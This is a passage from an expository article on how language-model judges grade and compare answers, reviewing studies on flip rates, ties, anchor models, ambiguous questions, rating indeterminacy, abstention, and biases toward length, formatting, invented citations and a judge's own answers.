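A coarse score can stay the same despite a small change, so a low reversal rate could just mean that the scores were insensitive. MT-Bench also has no answer key for most questions, and some users might reasonably prefer the rewritten answer. The team's other test avoids these problems by using requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and telling the judges to grade only whether the answer followed the rules.

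When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. Comparisons tied in 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt allowed ties. The researchers then took an answer that broke one or two rules and made it sound more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate at picking the answer that followed the rules, while the scores remained about as accurate as before. The scores could therefore detect broken rules even though they mostly ignored style. But scoring is well suited to checking a list of formatting rules, because an answer that meets every rule clearly earns a 7.

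Repeating a comparison can also change the winner. For Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and also scored each answer 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

Flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

The average flip rate was 13.6 per cent. It exceeded 20 per cent on 28 per cent of the questions and reached 56 per cent on one question, where no verdict had a majority. Yet the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini.

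Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice amplifies differences that do not exist. But the study has no human labels, so some of the differences may be real. Both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for their scores to differ, and Landesberg's results show that answers with equal scores can still differ. The unstable verdicts are a problem whether or not the differences are real. Setting the judges to their least random mode reduced the flip rate to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

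### How often the answers are really equal

Both sets of results can be right because they come from different mixtures of pairs. A judge comparing two answers can detect small differences in quality, but it also tends to pick a winner when there is no difference. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 pairs have tied scores. The judge picks the better answer 78 per cent of the time when there is one, but it still picks a winner when neither is better.

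| Pairs that are truly equal | Better answer picked | Worse answer picked | Winner named between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 31 | 9 | 60 |

Comparison recovers a lot of information that the scores had lost if few of the pairs are equal, but if many are, most of the winners it names reflect no real difference in quality. Landesberg's data show both effects. His figures imply that about 520 of the pairs with tied scores also had equal labels. Even if every tie that comparison declared was among these pairs, it must have named a winner in more than 60 per cent of them.

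Arbitrary verdicts do little harm to a ranking if they are random, because each item gains about as many wins as it loses. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-probability of that result by the strength gap between the two items, which is close to zero when they are evenly matched. In an extreme case reported by Brocai and Becker, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict when the order was swapped on only 22 per cent of the school texts, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. But the two judges' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

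Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge's consistency on the pairs that people rated furthest apart correlated strongly with the accuracy of its ranking (0.90), while its consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). A judge with low overall consistency may therefore still be suitable for ranking a wide range of texts. Low consistency matters more on a leaderboard of the best models, where most pairs are close, or when a system acts on each verdict.

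Errors that depend on an answer's style do not cancel out. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in rankings based on comparisons but less in rankings based on scores.

### Allowing ties

Letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, often fails to prevent meaningless winners. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their summary comparisons with four judges and two prompt layouts. In six of the eight settings, this made verdicts less consistent when the two summaries swapped places. When the prompt put the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice of the better summary less often, but on 26.4 per cent of pairs it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on just one of 1,200 pairs, yet its inconsistency rose from 53.2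 to 69.8 per cent.

The "Equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the summaries on four separate criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. Judging by separate criteria alone was usually less consistent than asking for an overall winner. Adding both the analysis and the "Equal" option reduced that method's inconsistency by 44 to 65 per cent, and the full method was more consistent than a plain forced choice in seven of the eight settings.

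The drawback was that the full method produced many ties. It gave a tie in both orders on 51 to 67 per cent of comparisons and a consistent winner on only 9 to 29 per cent. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of those ties were right. Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful, because one that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent but never identify the better answer.

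In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) checked which ties were correct. They paired plain answers with answers that contained source labels or citations, and had people judge samples of the pairs. Some pairs had the same content, so a tie was correct. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the evidence. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of those pairs.

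Three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, then compared the pairs under increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. Under the strictest prompt, the judges stopped choosing a worse answer because of its citations, and they still recognised a wrong final answer in at least 93 per cent of cases. But they began to declare ties on the pairs with a missing step, where people saw a clear difference. Some of the moderately strict prompts, which resemble instructions in common use, also had this effect.

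Removing the citations before the comparison worked better. One call to the judge reduced each pair to its content, including any gaps in the support, and a second call compared the results. The judges then picked the better answer in 96.5 to 100 per cent of the pairs with a missing step. An evaluator who tests only with equal answers would miss the problem with the strict prompt, because every tie would look like a success. The test also needs pairs in which people have confirmed a small difference.

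### Comparing every model with one opponent

Comparing n models with one another takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for each request, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval need far fewer because they compare every model with one fixed opponent, often called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of opponent matters, using 22 models and the 750 requests in Arena-Hard v2.0. Comparing all 231 pairs took 173,250 comparisons for each judge, while comparing the other 21 models with one opponent takes 15,750.

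After running all the pairs, the researchers used each of the 22 models in turn as the opponent and compared the resulting ranking with the full one. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.

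| Fixed opponent | Match with the all-pairs ranking | Match with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

With Gemma as the opponent, the ranking put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking, compared with 21 when o3 was the opponent. Models near the middle of the ranking generally made the best opponents. The strongest model, o3, made the worst, and Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, was nearly as bad.

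A very strong opponent gives little information about the other models because it beats almost all of them. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model, so wins and losses alone did not separate them. If 10 of 20 models beat the opponent on a request, the result separates 100 of the 190 possible pairs, compared with 19 if only one model beats it. The judges in this study also said whether a win was slight or clear, which separates more pairs. On average, a request separated 45 per cent of pairs with o3 as the opponent and 61 per cent with o3 Mini, the most informative opponent.

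This loss makes close models hard to tell apart. To detect that one model does better than another on 55 per cent of the requests that separate them, an evaluator needs about 617 such requests. The full benchmark would need 1,372 requests with o3 as the opponent and 1,012 even with o3 Mini, which is more than Arena-Hard has. Anand similarly estimates from his own data that, with one judge and 500 requests, two systems need to differ by about 10 points in win rate to be distinguishable from noise.

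Choosing a good opponent mainly helps to reproduce the ranking that the judge would have given with all the pairs, and cannot correct the judge's own preferences. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking, so even a ranking that matched it exactly would differ from people's votes on many models. Still, across five judges, the choice of opponent affected agreement with the human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge did, measured by the gap between the best and worst of each.

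Using one opponent also assumes that if model X beats the opponent and the opponent beats model Y, then X would beat Y. Tripathi and colleagues found that verdicts broke this rule in 7.6 per cent of samples with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 10.8 per cent with the 8B version. Most violations seem to come from pairs that the judge can hardly tell apart. Zarei and colleagues kept only groups of three summaries in which every pair had the same winner whichever summary came first. In at most 1.7 per cent of these groups, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, although the filter removed more than half of the original groups.

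Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, and using a natural opponent where one exists. For example, to compare a new training method with an existing one, they would use the newly trained model as the opponent and draw no conclusions about other pairs. For a longer ranking, they suggest avoiding the strongest and weakest models and first testing possible opponents on a small sample. In their tests, ten requests were enough to show which opponents would give little information. The best opponent depends on the models being ranked, so a benchmark that keeps the same one for years will eventually compare new models with a model that nearly all of them beat.

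## Ambiguous questions, answers and criteria

A judge model and a person can grade the same answer differently without either making a mistake. The question may have several readings. Someone who asks about transformers could mean the neural network, the films or the electrical device. The answer may be hedged or vaguer than the reference, so that it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Reasonable people may also apply the criterion differently, as they do when deciding whether a joke is toxic.

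### Questions with several readings

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, describe a case in which a judge arguably did well to break its instructions. The question, taken from real Google searches, was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference answer covered only one reading, who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model took the question to be about the characters, made that clear, and answered that they have no names. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the answer despite instructions to follow the reference.

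The researchers count this as the judge's only error in the 30 verdicts they checked by hand, but they find the answer hard to fault. (The book does name the girl, Sally, so if the answer was as they describe it, it was wrong on that reading too.)

The question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" comes from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators listed the possible readings of each question and an answer for each. It has two answers, Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. Of the 1,832 questions in the study, 58.5 per cent were ambiguous, with about three readings each. An evaluator can accept the answer to any of these readings, or only the answer to one reading chosen at random. The table shows the share of answers marked correct under each rule, and the share when the researchers spelled out the chosen reading in the question.

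| Tested model | One reading accepted | Any reading accepted | Question clarified, one reading accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45.3% | 59.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 52.4% | 42.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9% | 44.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.7% | 32.4% | 25.2% |

Accepting any reading of the question raised the scores by 7.7 to 16.5 points and left the ranking unchanged. Clarifying the question helped Gemini a lot but Qwen3 8B hardly at all. The weaker models mostly seem to have lacked the facts for the chosen reading, so misunderstanding the question was not the only reason they lost points under the strict rule.

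Some of the listed readings are also far-fetched, because the annotators found them afterwards by searching Wikipedia. One reading treats a question about what the dog in *Midsomer Murders* is called as a question about its breed. A judge that fails an answer for giving the dog's name would be following its instructions, but the verdict would provide little information about the tested model. It is therefore safer to accept an answer that fits any listed reading when the model cannot ask what the user meant. The strict rule makes more sense in a conversation, although the six models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only about 3 per cent of questions unless prompted to consider doing so.

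Short answers make the problem worse because they often leave out the words that show how the model interpreted the question. When asked who has the record for the most strikeouts, OLMo 2 13B named Nolan Ryan and specified that this was the record for a pitcher. When told to answer in one sentence, it named Ryan without mentioning pitchers. If the reference answer were the batter who struck out most often, a judge could tell from the longer answer that the model had answered a different question, but would see only a wrong name in the shorter one.

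### Telling the judge what the user wanted

The right answer to many requests depends on who is asking. Whether coffee is good for you, for instance, depends on whether you are pregnant or have high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, and found that 76 per cent were open-ended, 19 per cent subjective and 18 per cent incomplete.

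The team at the Allen Institute for AI had language models write the missing context as follow-up questions with possible answers. When a request asked for help with a pumpkin pie, the context covered dietary restrictions and the number of servings. People who checked the results judged 76 per cent of the follow-up questions important and 90 per cent of the answer sets realistic.

Human and model evaluators then compared pairs of responses to 1,881 queries in three settings.

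| Setting | Tested models saw the context | Evaluators saw the context |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Default responses, informed evaluators | No | Yes |
| Adapted responses | Yes | Yes |

Evaluators, both people and models, agreed with one another 3 to 10 percentage points more often when they had context. The explanations for more than 2,700 of the judgements also focused more on relevance and correctness and less on style. Context sometimes reversed the ranking of two models.

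Only the first two settings compare the same responses, so only they isolate the effect of context on the evaluators. In the third, the tested models wrote new responses to suit the context, so a reversal there does not mean that the standard verdicts were wrong. Higher agreement does not imply higher accuracy either, because a written context narrows what counts as a good response, and evaluators will agree more even if the person who sent the query wanted something else.

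The second setting can also show which users a model's default responses suit. Malaviya and colleagues found that these responses suited Western, high-income, and young or middle-aged users better than others, and people with a basic understanding of a topic better than experts. A judge given only the query cannot detect this, because the query does not specify whose needs the response should meet.

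### Answers between right and wrong

Even a clear question can get an answer that is hard to grade. Suppose the question is when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and the reference is 20 July 1969. "July 1969" is true but less specific, and "1969 or 1970" hedges between two years. If the question had also asked where it landed, the date alone would be a partial answer. A judge with only two grades has to call each of these answers correct or incorrect. Extra detail can also make an answer hard to grade, and it accounted for most of the false fails in the study of fire-safety rules.

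A judge can grade partial and hedged answers separately instead of marking every answer correct or wrong. In an invented example, a judge marks 60 of 100 answers correct, 15 partial, 5 hedged and 20 wrong. The model scores 60 per cent if only correct answers count and 80 per cent if partial and hedged ones count fully. The evaluator still has to choose a rule to get a single score, but readers can see how much the score depends on that rule.

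Model judges agree less with people when they have more grades to choose from. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions, using a reference answer and a rubric. It matched the human label on 76 per cent of answers (kappa 0.51) when there were two labels, but on only 57 per cent (kappa 0.34) when there were five, which included partially correct, contradictory and irrelevant.

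Some of this drop is unavoidable, because five labels give two graders more ways to disagree. The most common confusion was between correct and partially correct answers, a line that a two-label scheme also has to draw. But the judge also often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct, so the middle grade introduced a new kind of lenient error.

An evaluator can check whether labels depend on the prompt's wording by rewording the prompt and grading the same answers again, though this doesn't test whether the labels are correct. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade a small model's answers against references. When Claude graded 500 of the answers again with a reworded instruction, 97.4 per cent kept the same label.

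### A form instead of a verdict

Another approach is to ask the judge several narrow questions and have a program calculate the grade. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* does this with a grader called FactForm. Before grading, a language model searches Wikipedia and writes a short note of the relevant facts, or "none" if the passages do not settle the question. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer cannot bias it towards supporting evidence, and the same note can be used to grade every answer to that question.

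The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in five fields in a fixed order:

1. Whether the answer commits to something.
2. How the answer relates to the references.
3. Whether the note supports it.
4. Whether the judge's own knowledge supports it.
5. Whether it contains a false statement about the thing asked.

The program uses only the fields it needs and looks up the score in a table.

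| What the form shows | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the reference, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items requested, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the reference, note silent, judge thinks it is correct | 0.75 |
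| The same, but judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| The same, but judge thinks it is incorrect | 0 |

If the answer also contains a false statement about the thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The result is B in the final formula:

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

Here h is the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. For a less specific answer with a silent note and an h of 0.7, the final score is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.835. Categories that judges often confuse have similar values, so confusing "less specific" with "partial" changes the score by at most 0.25 points before the last step.

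The researchers fixed the design and then tested it on 998 new answers to trivia questions. Two people checked the facts for 400 of these, and 384 were labeled correct or incorrect. The table compares FactForm with some of the eight other graders. All the graders used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Mean score given to wrong answers | Mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers | Average of the two |
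|---|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Judge with references, two grades | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Judge with references, five grades | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |

FactForm had the lowest average error because it gave correct answers much more credit. It also gave wrong answers more credit than the two-grade judge did. At these rates, the two-grade judge would have the smaller error on any set where more than about 72 per cent of the answers were wrong, which can happen on a very hard benchmark.

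The comparison does not show how much the form itself contributed, because FactForm also used retrieved facts, while the other judges had only the references. The same paper had already found that facts help when the references are incomplete. A fairer test of the form would give the note to an ordinary judge as well.

### Criteria that people apply differently

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a criterion can be unclear. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, because even someone who means only emotional harm will find borderline cases. A definition in the prompt can remove the ambiguity but can only reduce the vagueness.

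For a borderline case, more than one grade may be right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual way of checking judges ignores this. Evaluators make each rater choose one label, take the majority as the ground truth, and select the judge that matches it most often. They could instead have raters mark every label they consider defensible, so that a rater choosing between "yes" and "no" could also answer "both".

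Forced choice can select the worse judge, as this invented example shows. A company wants to block any chatbot reply that someone could reasonably call toxic. It tests two judges on 100 replies.

| Replies | People, forced to choose | People, all defensible labels | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clearly toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic on 16, not toxic on 4 |
| 30 borderline | Not toxic | Both | Not toxic | Toxic |
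| 50 clearly acceptable | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

The company's policy is to block the 50 replies for which "toxic" is defensible. Judge A blocks 20 of them and makes the right decision on 70 replies in all. Judge B blocks 46 and makes the right decision on 96. But the company would pick Judge A if it went by the forced choices, because Judge A matches all 100 and Judge B only 66.

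People and Judge B both had to pick a label for the borderline cases, and they picked opposite ones. If the policy were to block only indisputably toxic replies, Judge A would be the better choice. The company cannot tell from the forced labels which judge suits which policy, because borderline and acceptable replies get the same label.

The missing information comes down to one number, which an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), calls β:

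β = P(rater also finds "toxic" defensible | rater chose "not toxic")

In the example, people chose "not toxic" for 80 replies and would have accepted "toxic" for 30 of those, so β is 30/80, or 0.375. An evaluator who knows β can use the forced choices to calculate the share of replies for which "toxic" is defensible: 0.20 + 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.50. Estimating β requires people to label a small sample in both ways. In the experiments, 100 items labeled both ways worked almost as well as full information.

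Guerdan and colleagues tested the approach on 11 grading tasks with 9 commercial models as judges. Selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31 per cent worse than selecting one by the sets of defensible labels. In one case from the earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on a measure of agreement for grading the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

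The 31 per cent figure depends on an assumption about which other labels the human raters would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only their forced choices. In the earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tried several values for β, based on what they had measured for the judges. Those values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency alone. The experiments are good evidence that the problem can be serious, but measuring how serious it is in practice would require asking people for both their forced choice and all the labels they would accept.

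The cheapest remedy they propose is to add an option such as "maybe", with a clear rule for when to use it. This adds no cost per item, but the judge has to use the option as people do, and judges often fail to do that with ties. They suggest comparing the judge with the full spread of human votes, instead of the majority label, when an evaluator has only forced-choice ratings and cannot collect more.

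### One reading applied to everything

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out the meaning. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that depict "sex acts", after a new state law prohibited such books. The district relied on the model's interpretation of what the phrase covered.

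People also often settle on one reading, but the paper gives three reasons why it matters more when a model does. The same model can apply its reading to a very large number of cases, users tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no way to appeal. The paper also cites cases where models used incompatible definitions of hate speech for moderation, and others where researchers reused model-written labels as the ground truth in new datasets, which makes one model's reading the standard for judging the next model.

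The argument is conceptual, and its examples illustrate the risk without measuring it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. A majority vote among people also discards minority readings, but anyone can check the individual votes to see how divided the raters were. A single call to a judge model leaves no such record, so an evaluator who uses one judge for a whole benchmark may never learn that a second reading existed.

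Defining an ambiguous term in the prompt does not always stop a judge from using its own interpretation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that safety judges largely kept to their usual standard when the prompt defined "unsafe" in an unfamiliar way. An evaluator who adds a definition should therefore include a few test items on which the new definition and the ordinary one lead to different grades.

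### Abstaining and passing items to people

A judge could also decline to grade an item and leave it to a person, but most judges rarely do so when the prompt merely allows it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models grade answers to 3,800 medical exam questions, with five answers to each. Graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it confidently. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51 per cent of their evaluations, and two of the strongest never did.

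Rare abstention may be acceptable if the verdicts are good. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as an individual physician agreed with the others (kappa 0.694 versus 0.709). But the physicians often disagreed with each other (average kappa 0.612 between pairs), so some of the judges' firm verdicts must have been on answers that divided the experts. The judges also ran at the lowest available reasoning settings, and might have abstained more often with more reasoning.

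When a judge abstains, the answer is not necessarily wrong. FactForm's developers had tried four earlier graders that could return "cannot judge", and between 79 and 89 per cent of the answers given this label were correct. That is close to the 82 per cent of answers that were correct in the pilot sample, so the label may have carried almost no information about whether an answer was right.

A benchmark score depends on how the evaluator counts answers that the judge declines to grade. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge returns "cannot judge" for 10 of the 100, including 8 correct ones. If it grades the rest perfectly, leaving out the 10 gives a score of 72/90, or 80 per cent, while counting them as wrong gives 72 per cent. FactForm avoids the problem by giving a score even when the judge is unsure. This suits a benchmark where nobody will review the uncertain answers, but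 if someone will, an abstention is more useful than a score of 0.5.

An evaluator can also decide, without asking the judge, which items to pass on. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. The threshold ranged from six runs to all ten. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Two labels | Five labels |
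|---|---|---|
| Answers graded, loosest setting | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 77.4% | 59.3% |
| Answers graded, strictest setting | 85.6% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 81.1% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy on the answers that only the loosest setting graded | 52% | 53% |

With two labels, the judge was right on about half of the answers that the strictest setting passed to people, no better than guessing. The method therefore found answers that the judge could not grade. But the judge gave the same wrong grade ten times on about 16 per cent of all the answers, and repeating the grading would not reveal those errors. With five labels, people would have to grade nearly half of the answers, and the judge had already graded about half of those correctly.

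If people correctly graded every answer passed to them, overall accuracy at the strictest setting would be about 84 per cent with two labels and 81 per cent with five. The gain with two labels is modest, and it requires ten times as many calls to the judge and human review of one answer in seven.

A second model may find ambiguous items with fewer calls than repeated runs of the first, since different models disagreed on 36.5 per cent of the ambiguous items in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. A decision model's probabilities offer another signal from a single call. Gan and colleagues trained theirs to give equal probabilities when the evidence was missing. They counted it as abstaining if its highest probability for K options was below (1 + 1/K) / 2, or 0.75 for two options. In one test item, a policy set a minimum age and the researchers had removed the applicant's age. The model gave "yes"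 a probability of 0.58, which counted as an abstention, while a Qwen model of similar size gave it 0.98.

The model gave a firm answer on 17.5 per cent of the 382 items with missing evidence. Its confidence was also a weak guide to its ordinary mistakes, because it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to one in five of its wrong answers. A confidence threshold would not send these answers to anyone for review, and neither would ten unanimous runs.

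These remedies work best when the evaluator starts by clarifying the prompt and the questions. A definition or a rule for partial answers takes one edit to the prompt, and the user's context takes one addition per question, which every tested model can share. Neither helps with a reading the evaluator has not thought of. A practical way to find such readings is to run two judges on a small sample and read the items on which they disagree. Once the evaluator has settled those readings in the prompt, people need to grade only the cases that remain open. For some of these, the most accurate label is that both grades are defensible.

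## Errors caused by an answer's style or its author

A judge's verdict can depend on how an answer is written or which model wrote it, even when the question and the criteria are clear. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of such biases, lists twelve. The usual test varies one feature of an answer, such as its length, while keeping the content the same, and checks whether the verdict changes.

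### Length

Researchers test for length bias by having a model pad an answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instructs the model to add sentences that are relevant "but semantically redundant" and contain no new information. An unbiased judge should call the two versions equal.

In *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 paper of the same title), Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Another 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. The score is the share of verdicts favoring the padded or formatted version minus the share favoring the other, so 0 means no overall preference.

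| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's preference for the shorter answer amounts to six pairs and may be noise. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time, but three of them also rewarded filler. Some judges even pass text with no real content.

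Outside such tests, length and content are hard to separate. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer clinical answer can cover more of what the doctor needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

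An evaluator can equalise length before the judge sees the answers, as Zarei and colleagues did with news summaries. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74 per cent of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The models had been asked for a set length, but only 7 to 60 per cent of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10 per cent of it. A program therefore counted the words and sent each summary back until it fitted. The longer summary then won about 57 per cent of decided pairs. Reduced bias may not explain the whole drop, because cutting a summary also removes information.

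The alternative is to correct the scores afterwards. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, from 2024, fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each request, it has this form:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φL))

Here θ is the model's strength against its opponent, L measures how much longer its answer is, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The evaluator then sets L to zero and recalculates the win rate. If θ is 0 and φL is 0.4, the model wins 60 per cent of the time before the correction and 50 per cent after it. The regression does not distinguish filler from substance, so it also removes credit that a model earned by giving a more complete answer.

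### Formatting

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown when the content was the same. Readers may find a formatted answer easier to use, so he also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o and between 73 and 97 per cent for the other four judges. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by almost 20 points, so the evidence that the judges favour markdown more than people do is strong for those near 97 per cent and weak for those near 73.

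Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google advises developers to use a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished presentation does not raise the accuracy score. Evaluators can also strip the formatting before grading, unless formatting is part of the task.

### Confidence and invented citations

Judge models rarely pick a wrong answer over a right one because it is better formatted. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had a model rewrite pairs of right and wrong answers so that the wrong one looked better. In one set of 500 pairs, the wrong answer presented its claim as definitely established while the right one hedged. In another, the wrong answer had equations and step headings while the right one was plain text. In a third, the wrong answer included scholarly jargon and invented citations, such as a study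 by a "Dr. Smith at MIT". They also used an existing set of arithmetic answers that tests for length bias. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confidence | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
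| Invented citations, judge warned about them | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| Invented citations, judge reviews its own verdict | 84.4% | 82.4% | 65.6% |

The study gives no scores for the pairs before rewriting, so some of the errors may have causes other than style. But the confidence and citation tests both use questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Claude got 99.0 per cent right on the confidence test and 78.8 per cent on the citation test, so the citations probably caused most of the difference.

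Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone had a larger effect on comparisons, but they used older models as judges and mostly questions without an answer key. Tone may matter mainly when the judge has no clear error to find.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) suggests that models may have learned to defer to citations because, in their training text, a citation is often treated as a sign that a claim is true. Deferring is often reasonable, but a judge without a search tool cannot check whether the cited study exists. *Belief in Authority* (2026) objects that artificially inserted cues like these are unrealistic, so the error rates may not carry over to answers that models write unprompted.

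A warning in the prompt worked best against invented citations. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while having Claude review its own verdict corrected only 28. In the reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning did little to correct errors caused by length or formatting. The review worked better on those, and raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4 to 91.6 per cent.

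These gains may overstate the warning's benefit, because the wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that avoided cited answers would have scored 100 per cent. Before using such a warning, an evaluator should add pairs in which the right answer has genuine citations, especially since Zhao and colleagues found that strict instructions to ignore citations made judges overlook real gaps in the evidence.

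### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge that usually picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers well ahead of the rest. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer only 18.8 per cent of the time, but its answers ranked last, so the low rate may reflect their quality rather than a bias against itself.

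Ansari and colleagues therefore kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

Self-preference = mean rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is 2 places. The judges did not see which model had written each answer.

| Judge | Wins for its own answer | Self-preference, in places |
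|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
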